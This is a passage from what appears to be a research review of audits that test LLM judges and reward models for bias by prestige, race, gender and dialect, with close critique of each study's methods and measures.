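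Fame had a similar effect. GPT-4o mini added 0.39 points when the author was one of the five leading men, which is more than the difference between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. The random names made no detectable difference. Three models rated papers by the five leading women lower than papers by the five leading men, but this compares only ten specific people, who may not be equally famous. There was no penalty for random female names, so fame is at least as likely an explanation as gender.

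Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose recent papers so that the models wouldn't know who had written them. But Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini recognised papers published after its training data ended. Economists often circulate drafts years before publication, so the models may have known who wrote some of the "anonymous" versions.

### Machine-learning papers

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, sampled 126 accepted and 126 rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked institutions and eight lower-ranked ones, had nine models rate the papers from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings.

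Most comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, every model favoured the higher-ranked institution more often than the lower-ranked one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. For accepted papers, it favoured the higher-ranked institution in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.4%.

The affiliation also changed some decisions. For four models, the researchers converted ratings into acceptances and rejections, and counted how many changed when they added an affiliation to an anonymous paper. With Gemini, adding a higher-ranked institution turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances, compared with 10.3% for a lower-ranked one. Across the four models, the difference between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions was three to nine papers out of 126.

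The higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions differ in location as well as rank. Four of the eight lower-ranked ones are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe or Vietnam, and none of the higher-ranked ones are in Africa or Southeast Asia. The researchers also matched the authors' names to each institution's country. The gap could therefore include a reaction to nationality or ethnicity. Comparing the Technical University of Munich with the University of Rostock, both of which are in the study, would avoid most of this problem.

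Some models cited the affiliation in their reviews. Gemini listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because of possible "resource constraints". Another review called an author's link to Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign". But in the hiring experiments with Claude 4 Sonnet, the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A model may treat an institution as an acceptable reason to give, even where it would not give race.

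Every model also favoured authors with 100 publications at top venues over authors with none, and nearly all favoured senior researchers over undergraduates. Gender effects were smaller and differed in direction between models.

All three audits included GPT-4o mini, and all three found that it favoured prestigious institutions.

| Audit | Comparison | Result for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | Two low-prestige universities with Harvard and Stanford | Scores 0.6% to 1.0% lower |
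| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | MIT and Harvard with no author details | Significantly higher ratings |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Eight higher-ranked institutions with eight lower-ranked ones | Higher-ranked won 15% of comparisons, lower-ranked 6% to 7% |

This agreement makes the evidence on prestige stronger than the hiring audits' evidence on race, where the same model sometimes favoured different groups in different tasks. But all the models in these three audits date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

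### Did the stated ratings conceal a larger bias?

A model that rates a paper 6 has usually also assigned some probability to 5 and 7. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate a "soft" rating for seven of the nine models:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r), for r from 1 to 10.

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 5 when the author is at MIT, but 55% and 45% when the author is at the University of Gondar. It states a 6 both times, but the soft ratings are 5.60 and 5.55, so the MIT author scores slightly higher.

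Soft ratings eliminated almost all the ties. Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons by its stated ratings and in 68.6% by its soft ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that training may have hidden the models' preference without removing it.

Rounding is a simpler explanation for the jump. The researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 was enough to win, and they reported the number of wins but not their size. Leaving out ties gives a fairer comparison, which the table shows for four of the models on accepted papers.

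| Model | Ties, stated | Ties, soft | Higher-ranked share of other comparisons, stated | Higher-ranked share of other comparisons, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94.2% | 4.8% | 74% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 80.5% | 4.9% | 72% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.5% | 20.5% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 15.5% | 61% | 67% |

The soft ratings favoured the higher-ranked institutions more consistently than the stated ratings in only two of the seven models, both versions of Llama, and in none of the models on rejected papers. The probabilities reveal a preference on papers where the stated ratings tie, which matters to anyone who ranks papers by those probabilities, but they don't show that the preference is large or that training hid it.

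### Authority and identity in everyday answers

LLM judges more often compare answers to ordinary questions than research papers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduce JudgeBiasBench, a test of 12 biases that include authority, gender and race. Each item has two answers, one of which people had preferred. The researchers edit the pair in a way that might tempt a judge to choose the worse answer, and calculate a bias sensitivity rate:

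BSR = (judgments correct before the edit and wrong after it) / (judgments correct before the edit).

The results below are for four general-purpose models.

| Judge | Authority | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 8.9% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2% | 16.3% | 21.7% |

The authority test doesn't hold the content fixed. A language model rewrites both answers, adding citations or authoritative references to the worse one and removing them from the better one. Another model then discards pairs in which the better answer no longer seems better. If a judge's verdict changes, the cause could be the references or any other change in wording.

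The gender and race tests add a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. They compare this with the same answer without the statement, not with one that says "I am a man". A judge might mark down any answer that opens with an irrelevant personal remark, so the rates can't be read as measures of bias against women or Black people.

The rate also counts only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Its overall rate is 10.2%, but its accuracy fell by only 93 judgments out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also report a McNemar test of the two counts.

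*Inside the Unfair Judge* measures how much a cue changes the average score on a scale from 1 to 10, using 4,500 questions and seven judges. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave an average score of 5.84 without any cue.

| Cue | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Label "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 |
| Label "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Invented academic citation | +0.02 |
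| "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Author said to belong to a well-regarded group | −0.19 |
| Author said to belong to a badly regarded group, such as extremists | −0.94 |

The labels and group descriptions leave the answer unchanged, and the citation edits insert markers into the existing prose, so the versions are closer to matched pairs than the rewritten answers in JudgeBiasBench. For all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them. GPT-4.1's scores changed least, falling by an average of 0.36 points across the unfavourable cues. However, "prestige" here means the reputation of an AI model, and an extremist is not comparable to a racial group, so these results are weak evidence of how judges treat universities or demographic groups.

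The researchers also asked people whether the citation and group cues made an answer worse. Average ratings stayed between 2.96 and 3.04, where 3 meant equal quality, so the researchers conclude that the judges overreacted. But the people compared the two versions directly and could see that the answers were otherwise the same, while the judges saw one version at a time. People who saw only an answer marked as unsupported might have scored it lower too.

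### Is affiliation evidence of quality?

People also disagree about this question in peer review. Howell and colleagues argue that an author's affiliation can be informative in ordinary life, but not in their experiment. The paper is the same whichever university appears on it, so any difference in scores can only be a response to the university's status.

The researchers know that the paper is the same, but the model doesn't have that information. The text of a paper also leaves out things that affect its quality, such as how carefully the authors collected the data. A reviewer might reasonably use the affiliation to guess these, just as an employer might use a group average to guess what a résumé omits.

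A simple model shows how large a gap this could justify. Suppose a reviewer's reading of the text gives a score s, which equals the paper's true quality plus an error with variance σ². Papers from group g have an average quality μ_g and a variance τ². If both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate of a paper's quality is

(τ²s + σ²μ_g) / (τ² + σ²).

For identical texts s is the same, so the estimates for groups A and B differ by

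[σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (μ_A − μ_B).

If papers from prestigious universities are 4 points better on average, and σ² is a quarter of τ², the score difference is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points. This matches the gap in GPT-4o-mini's editor scores. The audit therefore can't show whether the model used affiliation accurately or gave it too much weight. To find out, we would need to know the true difference in quality between the two groups' papers and the size of the model's reading errors.

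Models' beliefs about institutions may be inaccurate. Howell and colleagues had a related model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the authors in their experiment. It gave authors at the low-prestige universities about 63% fewer publications and was far less likely to give them tenure. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The CVs show that GPT-4.1-nano misrepresents academic careers, but not that GPT-4o-mini relied on a similar distortion when it scored the papers.

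Evidence from human editors is also ambiguous. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 1994 study by David Laband and Michael Piette, which found that journals were more likely to accept papers by authors connected to the editor, but that these papers also received more citations. The editors may have been good at spotting strong work, but the citations don't prove it, because the people who cite a paper can also see who wrote it.

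Judging a paper by its author's affiliation can be unfair even when affiliation predicts quality. A careful researcher at Bridgewater State would lose points because of other people's papers from the same university, and the lower score could make it harder to move to a better-known one. Journals that hide authors' identities from reviewers have decided that affiliation should not count, whatever it predicts. Under that rule, any effect of affiliation is a fault, and to detect it an audit only needs to change the affiliation while keeping the text the same.

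Pataranutaporn et al. and Howell et al. both recommend removing names and affiliations before a model reviews a paper. Howell et al. add that this should work better with models than with people, because a model sees only the text it receives, whereas people often recognise established authors. But in their own work, GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the papers without the names, so deleting them is not enough. A journal can check for this by asking the model to name each anonymised submission's authors, although a model that can't name them may still recognise the work.

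## Do reward models score the same text differently by race or gender?

Several reward models do, but which group scores higher varies with the training data and with where the race or gender cue appears. A reward model scores a response together with the prompt it answers, so an auditor can put the cue in three places.

| Where the cue appears | Versions to compare | What a gap could train the policy model to do |
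|---|---|---|
| In the response, as a statement about its author | The same answer opening with "I am a woman" or "I am a man" | Write as if it belonged to the favoured group |
| In the prompt, as a fact about the user | The same answer to a Black user and to a white user | Answer the two users differently, if the reward model's preference between answers changes |
| In the text, as a fact about the people it describes | "The technician told the customer that he [or she] could pay with cash" | Mention one group more often, or describe people by stereotype |

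A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, it might score men's and women's answers alike but still prefer sentences in which the nurse is a woman.

### Answers that open with "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on public preference data and then added short statements of identity to the answers. Their main example uses Reddit's legal advice forum, where upvotes show which of two comments readers preferred. After training on these comparisons, Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, picked the more upvoted comment 79% of the time.

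The model scores a text containing both answers twice, once with each answer first. Its choice is the answer that scored higher when it came first, so position can't favour either answer.

The researchers defined two measures. The win-rate deviation shows how often the model prefers one of two identical answers because of the statement in front of it:

ω(p₁, p₂) = (1/N) Σ M(q, p₁ + a, p₂ + a) − 0.5.

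Here q is a question, a is one of N answers, and p₁ and p₂ are the two statements. M is 1 if the model picks the copy with p₁ and 0 if it picks the other. An unbiased model would score 0, and one that always picked p₁ would score 0.5.

The accuracy deviation shows whether the statements can outweigh real differences between answers:

α(p₁, p₂) = acc(p₁, p₂) − acc(none, none).

The term acc(p₁, p₂) is the share of pairs in which the model picks the more upvoted answer when that answer carries p₁ and the other carries p₂. The table gives win rates (the deviation plus 0.5) and changes in accuracy for the legal advice model.

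| Statements compared | Win rate of the first | Accuracy change, first on the better answer | Accuracy change, first on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" and none | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| "I am a man" and none | 93.0% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| "I am a woman" and "I am a man" | 90.5% | +5.8 | −9.2 |
| "I am black" and none | 99.4% | +8.0 | −15.2 |
| "I am white" and none | 90.6% | +0.8 | −4.7 |
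| "I am black" and "I am white" | 79.4% | +7.2 | −10.2 |

When only the worse answer opened with "I am a woman", accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. The gains are smaller than the losses at least partly because the model was already right about most pairs.

Kumar and colleagues did not test a neutral statement, such as "I am a commuter", so the comparisons with no statement can't isolate the effect of gender or race. Answers that opened with "I am a man" also outscored answers with no statement 93.0% of the time. The model evidently scores almost any answer higher when it opens with a remark of this kind. This may be because popular comments on a legal forum often begin with the author's credentials ("I am a lawyer"), but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

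Comparing "I am a woman" with "I am a man" avoids most of this problem, because the two statements have the same form. The copy with "I am a woman" won 90.5% of the time. Even the smallest lead counts as a win, so the win rate measures only how consistent the preference is. The accuracy figures show that it is also strong. Accuracy was about 85% when the better answer carried "woman" and the worse one "man", and about 70% when the statements were swapped. At least 15% of the model's choices therefore depended on which answer carried which statement. When both answers carried the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

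The researchers repeated the test with three other Reddit forums and several other base models. The trained models consistently preferred women to men and tended to prefer Black authors to Hispanic ones and Hispanic authors to white ones. The base models had not shared these preferences before training. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "Hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. The models' convergence after training is good evidence that the Reddit data produced the pattern, though it doesn't show which feature of the comments did.

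Training reward models on different data reversed part of the legal advice result, so that result can't be generalised to models trained on other data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which a language model wrote the responses, preferred answers that didn't state the author's race or gender, perhaps because chatbots rarely introduce themselves as women or men. They still tended to prefer women to men, but they preferred white authors to Black ones, although the racial results were noisy. Real answers seldom open with such statements, which Kumar and colleagues present as a diagnostic tool, not as a sample of what reward models usually score.

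### The same answer for different users

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, put the cue in the prompt instead. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. A language model then identified 1,737 pairs in which this difference should not change the answer, about half of them health questions.

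An appendix describes the researchers' test of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reward model. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored every answer under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only answers without gendered or racial words that would have to change with the prompt, so both scores are for identical text.

| Result | Race (white minus Black) | Gender (male minus female) |
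|---|---|---|
| Average score difference | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Comparisons favouring the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference for answers written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average difference for answers written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The 0.24 gap can't be converted into a rater preference, because the two scores belong to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would choose a response scoring 0.24 higher 56% of the time, but only when both responses answer the same prompt. Raters never chose between an answer to a white user and an answer to a Black user, so the preference data don't determine how the two sets of scores should compare. The 69.0% figure has the same weakness, because adding 1 to every score under the Black prompts would make most comparisons favour those prompts without changing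 which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

Such a shift has no effect on GRPO, a common training method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. It could matter if a developer used a single cutoff for all prompts. For example, keeping only answers that score above 5 would discard more of the answers to Black users.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying. Here, W is an answer written for a white prompt and B is an answer written for a Black prompt. On average, moving from the Black prompt to the white prompt raises W's score by 0.331 and B's by 0.153, so W gains 0.178 relative to B. A constant shift in scores between the prompts would not affect this difference. If the model rated the two answers equally under the Black prompt, the formula would predict a 54% preference for W under the white prompt. For gender, the corresponding gain is 0.291 and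 the predicted preference is 57%.

Demir and colleagues split each gain equally between the two prompts and describe each half as the bonus an answer gets under its own prompt, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not remove this bonus, so training can reward the policy model for answering the two groups differently. The researchers' own training runs increased such differences.

Some of the bonus may be legitimate. The language model that classified the prompts may have missed some where race or gender matters, especially among the health questions, and a good reward model should prefer a tailored answer to those. Changing race moved the score by 0.51 on average, ignoring direction, which is about twice the average shift towards white prompts. But the appendix includes no neutral change to the prompt for comparison, such as a different hobby, so it is unclear how much of this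 movement is due to race.

### Stereotypes about people in the text

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, of which 16 are dedicated reward models and 11 are policy models whose training implies a score for each response. To measure stereotyping, the study used 2,123 sentence pairs from the StereoSet dataset. One pair begins with "My professor is a Hispanic man" and continues with either "He came here illegally" or "He is a legal citizen". The study also used 240 pairs from WinoGender, in which only a pronoun changes, as in the sentence about the technician.

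They report each result as log-odds. The table shows these converted back into percentages of pairs for the five models they studied most closely. In every column except the last, a figure below 50% means the model usually preferred the stereotype.

| Model | All stereotype pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | "She" preferred to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% | 27% |
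| ArmoRM-8B | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% | 47% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 65% |

On StereoSet, Skywork-8B looks neutral overall only because opposite tendencies cancel. It usually scored the stereotype higher in pairs about gender and professions, but lower in pairs about race and religion. The overall figure also depends on the mix of pairs, which includes 976 about race and only 242 about gender.

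The same imbalance appears in the larger group. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly avoided them. For race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven avoided it.

The StereoSet items keep the group the same and change the claim about it, so they are not matched pairs in this report's sense. A model might prefer one continuation for its style or plausibility. An auditor would also have to score the same two continuations after "My professor is a white man" to find out whether the professor's ethnicity matters.

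The pronoun pairs do change only the cue, and the results varied by model. Skywork-8B scored the "he" version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the "she" version higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B was almost evenly split, yet its scores favored gender stereotypes most strongly of the five models. Both can be true because a model that scored "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses could still split evenly overall.

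StereoSet also includes unrelated sentences, which serve as a positive control. Four of the five models scored the stereotype higher than an irrelevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs, so the context clearly affected their scores. InternLM2-7B, the model that favored stereotypes least, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, that figure fell to 13%, and the share of pairs in which the model scored the anti-stereotype above the stereotype fell from 59% to 45%. The model's apparent fairness therefore depended on the unusual prompt that lacked this instruction.

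The pronoun results are even less stable. A similar instruction changed 9% to 32% of decisions, depending on the model, and Skywork-8B's preference for "he" fell from 73% to 61%. Even scoring the same texts in batches of a different size, which slightly alters the rounding, changed 2% to 20% of decisions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez advise readers not to interpret small differences between pronouns. Most of the stereotype results by category were more stable. Gender, profession and race scores that were clearly different from zero kept their direction under the new instruction.

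### Are better reward models less biased?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. Among the 24 models with a published score, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (rank correlation 0.56, p = 0.004). They also tended to avoid gender stereotypes less, but this could be due to chance (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.07).

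The gender trend mostly reflects the mix of models. The policy models are close to neutral on gender and tend to score lower on RewardBench, while dedicated reward models give higher scores to gender stereotypes at every level of RewardBench performance. Among the 13 dedicated reward models with a RewardBench score, the gender correlation is 0.18 (p = 0.57).

The racial correlation is stronger among those 13 models, at 0.73, but it comes mainly from differences between families of base models. It disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same family. A developer who switches to a higher-scoring reward model from the same base-model family therefore has little reason to expect fewer racial stereotypes.

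*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), an earlier study, also found that models differ. It tested seven reward models on StereoSet and on BBQ, a set of questions that check whether a model relies on stereotypes. One BBQ item describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One model, Beaver, never chose that answer on any question, while Pythia-1B often chose it even when the text identified the culprit.

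UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ but preferred stereotypes on StereoSet across all the demographic groups, so a good score on one test of bias doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that UltraRM chose the stereotype in 68% of pairs, which makes the StereoSet result more credible.

Describing a person in the prompt or telling the model to answer as, say, a woman did not reliably reduce stereotyping. On StereoSet, such prompts made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to prefer stereotypes but made DeBERTa less likely to. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the results may not hold for newer reward models.

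### Groups named as answers, and people in images

Reward models can also score text lower merely for mentioning a group. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score about 7,500 people, things and concepts as answers to a question about which is the greatest ever, then compared the rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between such items. "Black people" ranked about 203rd on the website and about 6,591st in the models' average ranking.

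The researchers suspect that training against harmful content is the cause, because groups that people often insult appear disproportionately in responses that raters rejected. "Human sexual activity" ranks 45th among visitors but 5,913th among the models, which fits this explanation. However, the website's users are not a representative sample, and one rank doesn't show how the models treat Black people compared with other groups.

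*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant unfairness between groups in eight reward models, using a dataset built from the metadata of research papers. When the groups' texts differ in content, as real papers do, a gap in scores is more like an adverse impact ratio than the result of a correspondence audit.

Other reward models score generated images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared their scores for sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked images of white people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones.

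For occupations, the gender gaps broadly followed US employment statistics, with men's faces scoring higher in jobs held mostly by men. The images also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, so the comparisons are less exact than those made by changing one word in a text.

### Comparing gaps between models

Reward models score on very different scales, although in principle the Bradley–Terry formula gives them all the same unit, because a lead of 1 always predicts a 73% chance of being preferred. In a test of single-word answers to one question, Christian and colleagues found average scores ranging from −30.4 for one model to +16.6 for another. Two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged −30.4 and −9.3.

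Some models don't follow the formula. ArmoRM-8B, for example, predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them into one score. Models that do follow it can still be over- or underconfident. Doubling all of a model's scores would change the percentages it predicts but not how it ranks the answers.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found an average occupational gender gap, ignoring direction, of 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. They warn against comparing the two, yet they cite the 0.002 as a sign that ArmoRM-8B is unbiased. That model's scores barely vary (their standard deviation was below 0.032 in the test of single-word answers), so its gaps would look tiny however biased it was.

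Scale also affects Elle's comparison of reward models with public opinion. Elle turned each model's scores for possible survey answers into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked in a similar order, from closest to least close, across models. The closest groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

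Two answers that score 1 and 0 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, but if the model's scale were ten times wider, they would score 10 and 0 and get nearly 100% and 0%. Differences in scale could therefore explain some of the variation between models. They could also affect how the groups rank, because models with narrow scales give answers nearly equal probabilities, which best match groups whose members disagree most.

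The table shows which measures avoid these problems.

| Measure | Affected by a shift between prompts? | Affected by the model's scale? | Shows the size of the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap for one response under two prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of such comparisons favouring one group | Yes | No | No |
| Score gap between two responses to one prompt | No | Yes | Only within one model |
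| Win rate or log-odds for two responses to one prompt | No | No | No |
| Score gap divided by the effect of a known difference in quality, both under one prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy deviation | No | No | Yes, relative to the differences in quality in the dataset |

Suppose a cue changes one model's scores by 0.2 and another's by 0.02. If good answers score 4 points higher than poor ones on the first model and 0.1 points higher on the second, the cue's effect is 5% of that difference on the first and 20% on the second. The second model is then more biased, even though its raw gap is smaller. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a related method, rescaling each model's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them. The accuracy deviation needs no rescaling, but a cue can overturn more choices when the answers are close in quality, so auditors should compare models on the same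 set of answers.

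## Can the method detect bias about dialect and writing style?

Yes, but less precisely than it can detect a reaction to a name. An auditor can replace Emily with Lakisha and leave every other word alone, whereas putting a text into another dialect means rewriting it. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly. A translator who turns this into "he is working" changes the meaning, and one who writes "he is usually at work" changes the length. If a judge then scores the two versions differently, the cause could be the dialect or the translation. (Researchers also call the dialect African American Language or African American Vernacular English.)

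### One speaker, two voices

Wallace Lambert and colleagues at McGill University faced a similar problem in the 1960s when they studied what bilingual French Canadians thought of English and French. They recorded one bilingual speaker in both languages and played the recordings to listeners, who believed they were hearing different people. The listeners rated each "speaker" on traits such as intelligence and dependability. Because the same person spoke in both recordings, or guises, the difference in ratings could not be due to one speaker having a more pleasant voice. Linguists call this the matched-guise method.

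Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They showed a model each of two versions of a tweet and asked about the person who wrote it, without mentioning race. For example, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in one version and "feel too real" in the other. They then compared how strongly the model associated each version with various adjectives and jobs.

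The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the strongest stereotypes about African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. But when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive, so an audit that stated people's race would have missed the prejudice.

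The models linked speakers of African American English less with jobs such as professor and economist, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. These tasks differ greatly from real hiring or sentencing, but the results show that the associations can affect decisions.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random noise. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against departures from standard English could fully explain the results. Some of their comparisons used tweets with different meanings, because topic and dialect are correlated in real life. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of topic, but they report similar results for pairs with matched meanings.

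More recent models show the same tendency. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Even when the models rated each tweet separately, the standard English versions scored higher on positive traits such as intelligence and lower on negative ones such as laziness. The gap was largest for traits such as articulation, which a model may take to include standard grammar, and smallest for determination.

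The bias grew when the models were given both tweets together. DeepSeek-V3's Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, rose by 52% on average. The average size of the differences also rose, which would not happen if the side-by-side comparison had only made the ratings less noisy. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase, so it may depend on the model.

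Much of this evidence comes from the same collection of 2,019 tweets, which crowdworkers rewrote in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues both took their pairs from it. If the crowdworkers tidied up spelling and punctuation as well as grammar, the pairs in both studies differ in more than dialect. Quirks in the templates of a résumé audit can affect its results in the same way.

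### Two studies of reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. Ten of its rules change the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and ten more respell words to match their pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

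All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When the PIN question was in standard English, one model preferred an answer that refused to help, but after translation it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

The researchers then compared standard and translated answers to the same prompt. All 17 models scored the standard answers higher. The user's dialect made little difference to the gap, which averaged d = 0.62 for prompts in standard English and 0.57 for prompts in African American English. Since both answers followed the same prompt, a general shift in scores between prompts can't explain this gap.

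The translations could explain some of it. Speakers of the dialect had rated texts made with these respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer has "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that marked this answer down might be reacting to an apparent typo.

Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them from the same collection of tweets. Nine models scored the African American English version significantly higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no clear preference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike what reward models normally score, so this result doesn't refute the first one. But the consistent penalty appeared only in text translated by software.

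The RewardBench pairs were also translated from the standard version into dialect, while the human-written pairs were translated from dialect into the standard version. If reward models give lower scores to text with traces of translation, that would lower the dialect scores in the first test and the standard scores in the second. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) changed the dialect of the question instead. It used 1,200 reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten in their dialect. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after each version of the problem. Five gave it a significantly higher score after the standard version, three gave it a higher score after the dialect version, and two showed no clear difference.

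The direction also depended on the task. In the table, a positive gap means that the answer scored higher after the standard English question.

| Task | Average gap across ten reward models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These averages combine models with very different scales, so models whose scores vary widely have the most influence. A gap of 0.01 was highly significant for one model, while a gap of 0.03 was indistinguishable from chance for another. The standardised effects were small for every task, with d at most 0.25.

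Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This shows that reward models don't penalise every dialect word, but it isn't a matched comparison of dialects, because the words differ in meaning and "Calculate" would be an odd answer in any dialect.

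The same pattern appeared for words from Singaporean and Chicano English, and more weakly for Appalachian English. The average effect for Indian English was close to zero. Indian and Singaporean English are established varieties, and the texts in them came from translation rules, so these scores don't measure how a model treats English learners' mistakes.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things.

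| | *Rejected Dialects* | *The Dialect Tax* |
|---|---|---|
| Text that changed dialect | The answer, in the clearest test | The question |
| Source of the dialect text | Translation rules | Speakers of the dialect |
| Reward models | 17 | 10 others |
| Result | All scored standard answers higher | Direction varied by model and task |

A reward model could penalise answers written in African American English without consistently giving lower scores to answers for people who write in it. The penalty that Mire and colleagues found would discourage policy models from writing in the dialect, but shifting the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount would have no effect under GRPO.

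It is still unclear how reward models treat natural dialect in chatbot answers. To find out, researchers would need speakers of African American English to write answers to ordinary prompts in both dialects. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting such pairs.

A low score may also reflect poor understanding of a dialect rather than prejudice against it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the reasoning problems in standard English and 88.0% in African American English when it reasoned step by step. Misreading a dialect answer is still unfair to its author, but fixing the problem would require improving the judge's comprehension as well as reducing its prejudice.

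### Rewriting a text twice

Human translation is slow, so auditors often use a language model instead. Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite, which creates a second difference between the versions. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing two rewrites and discarding the original. The first rewrite removes the feature under study and the second, made from the first, puts it back, so the model has tidied both versions.

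Write r for the reward score and y for a text that has the feature. Comparing the original with a single rewrite gives

r(y) − r(y rewritten without the feature).

RATE instead calculates

r(that rewrite, rewritten with the feature) − r(y rewritten without the feature).

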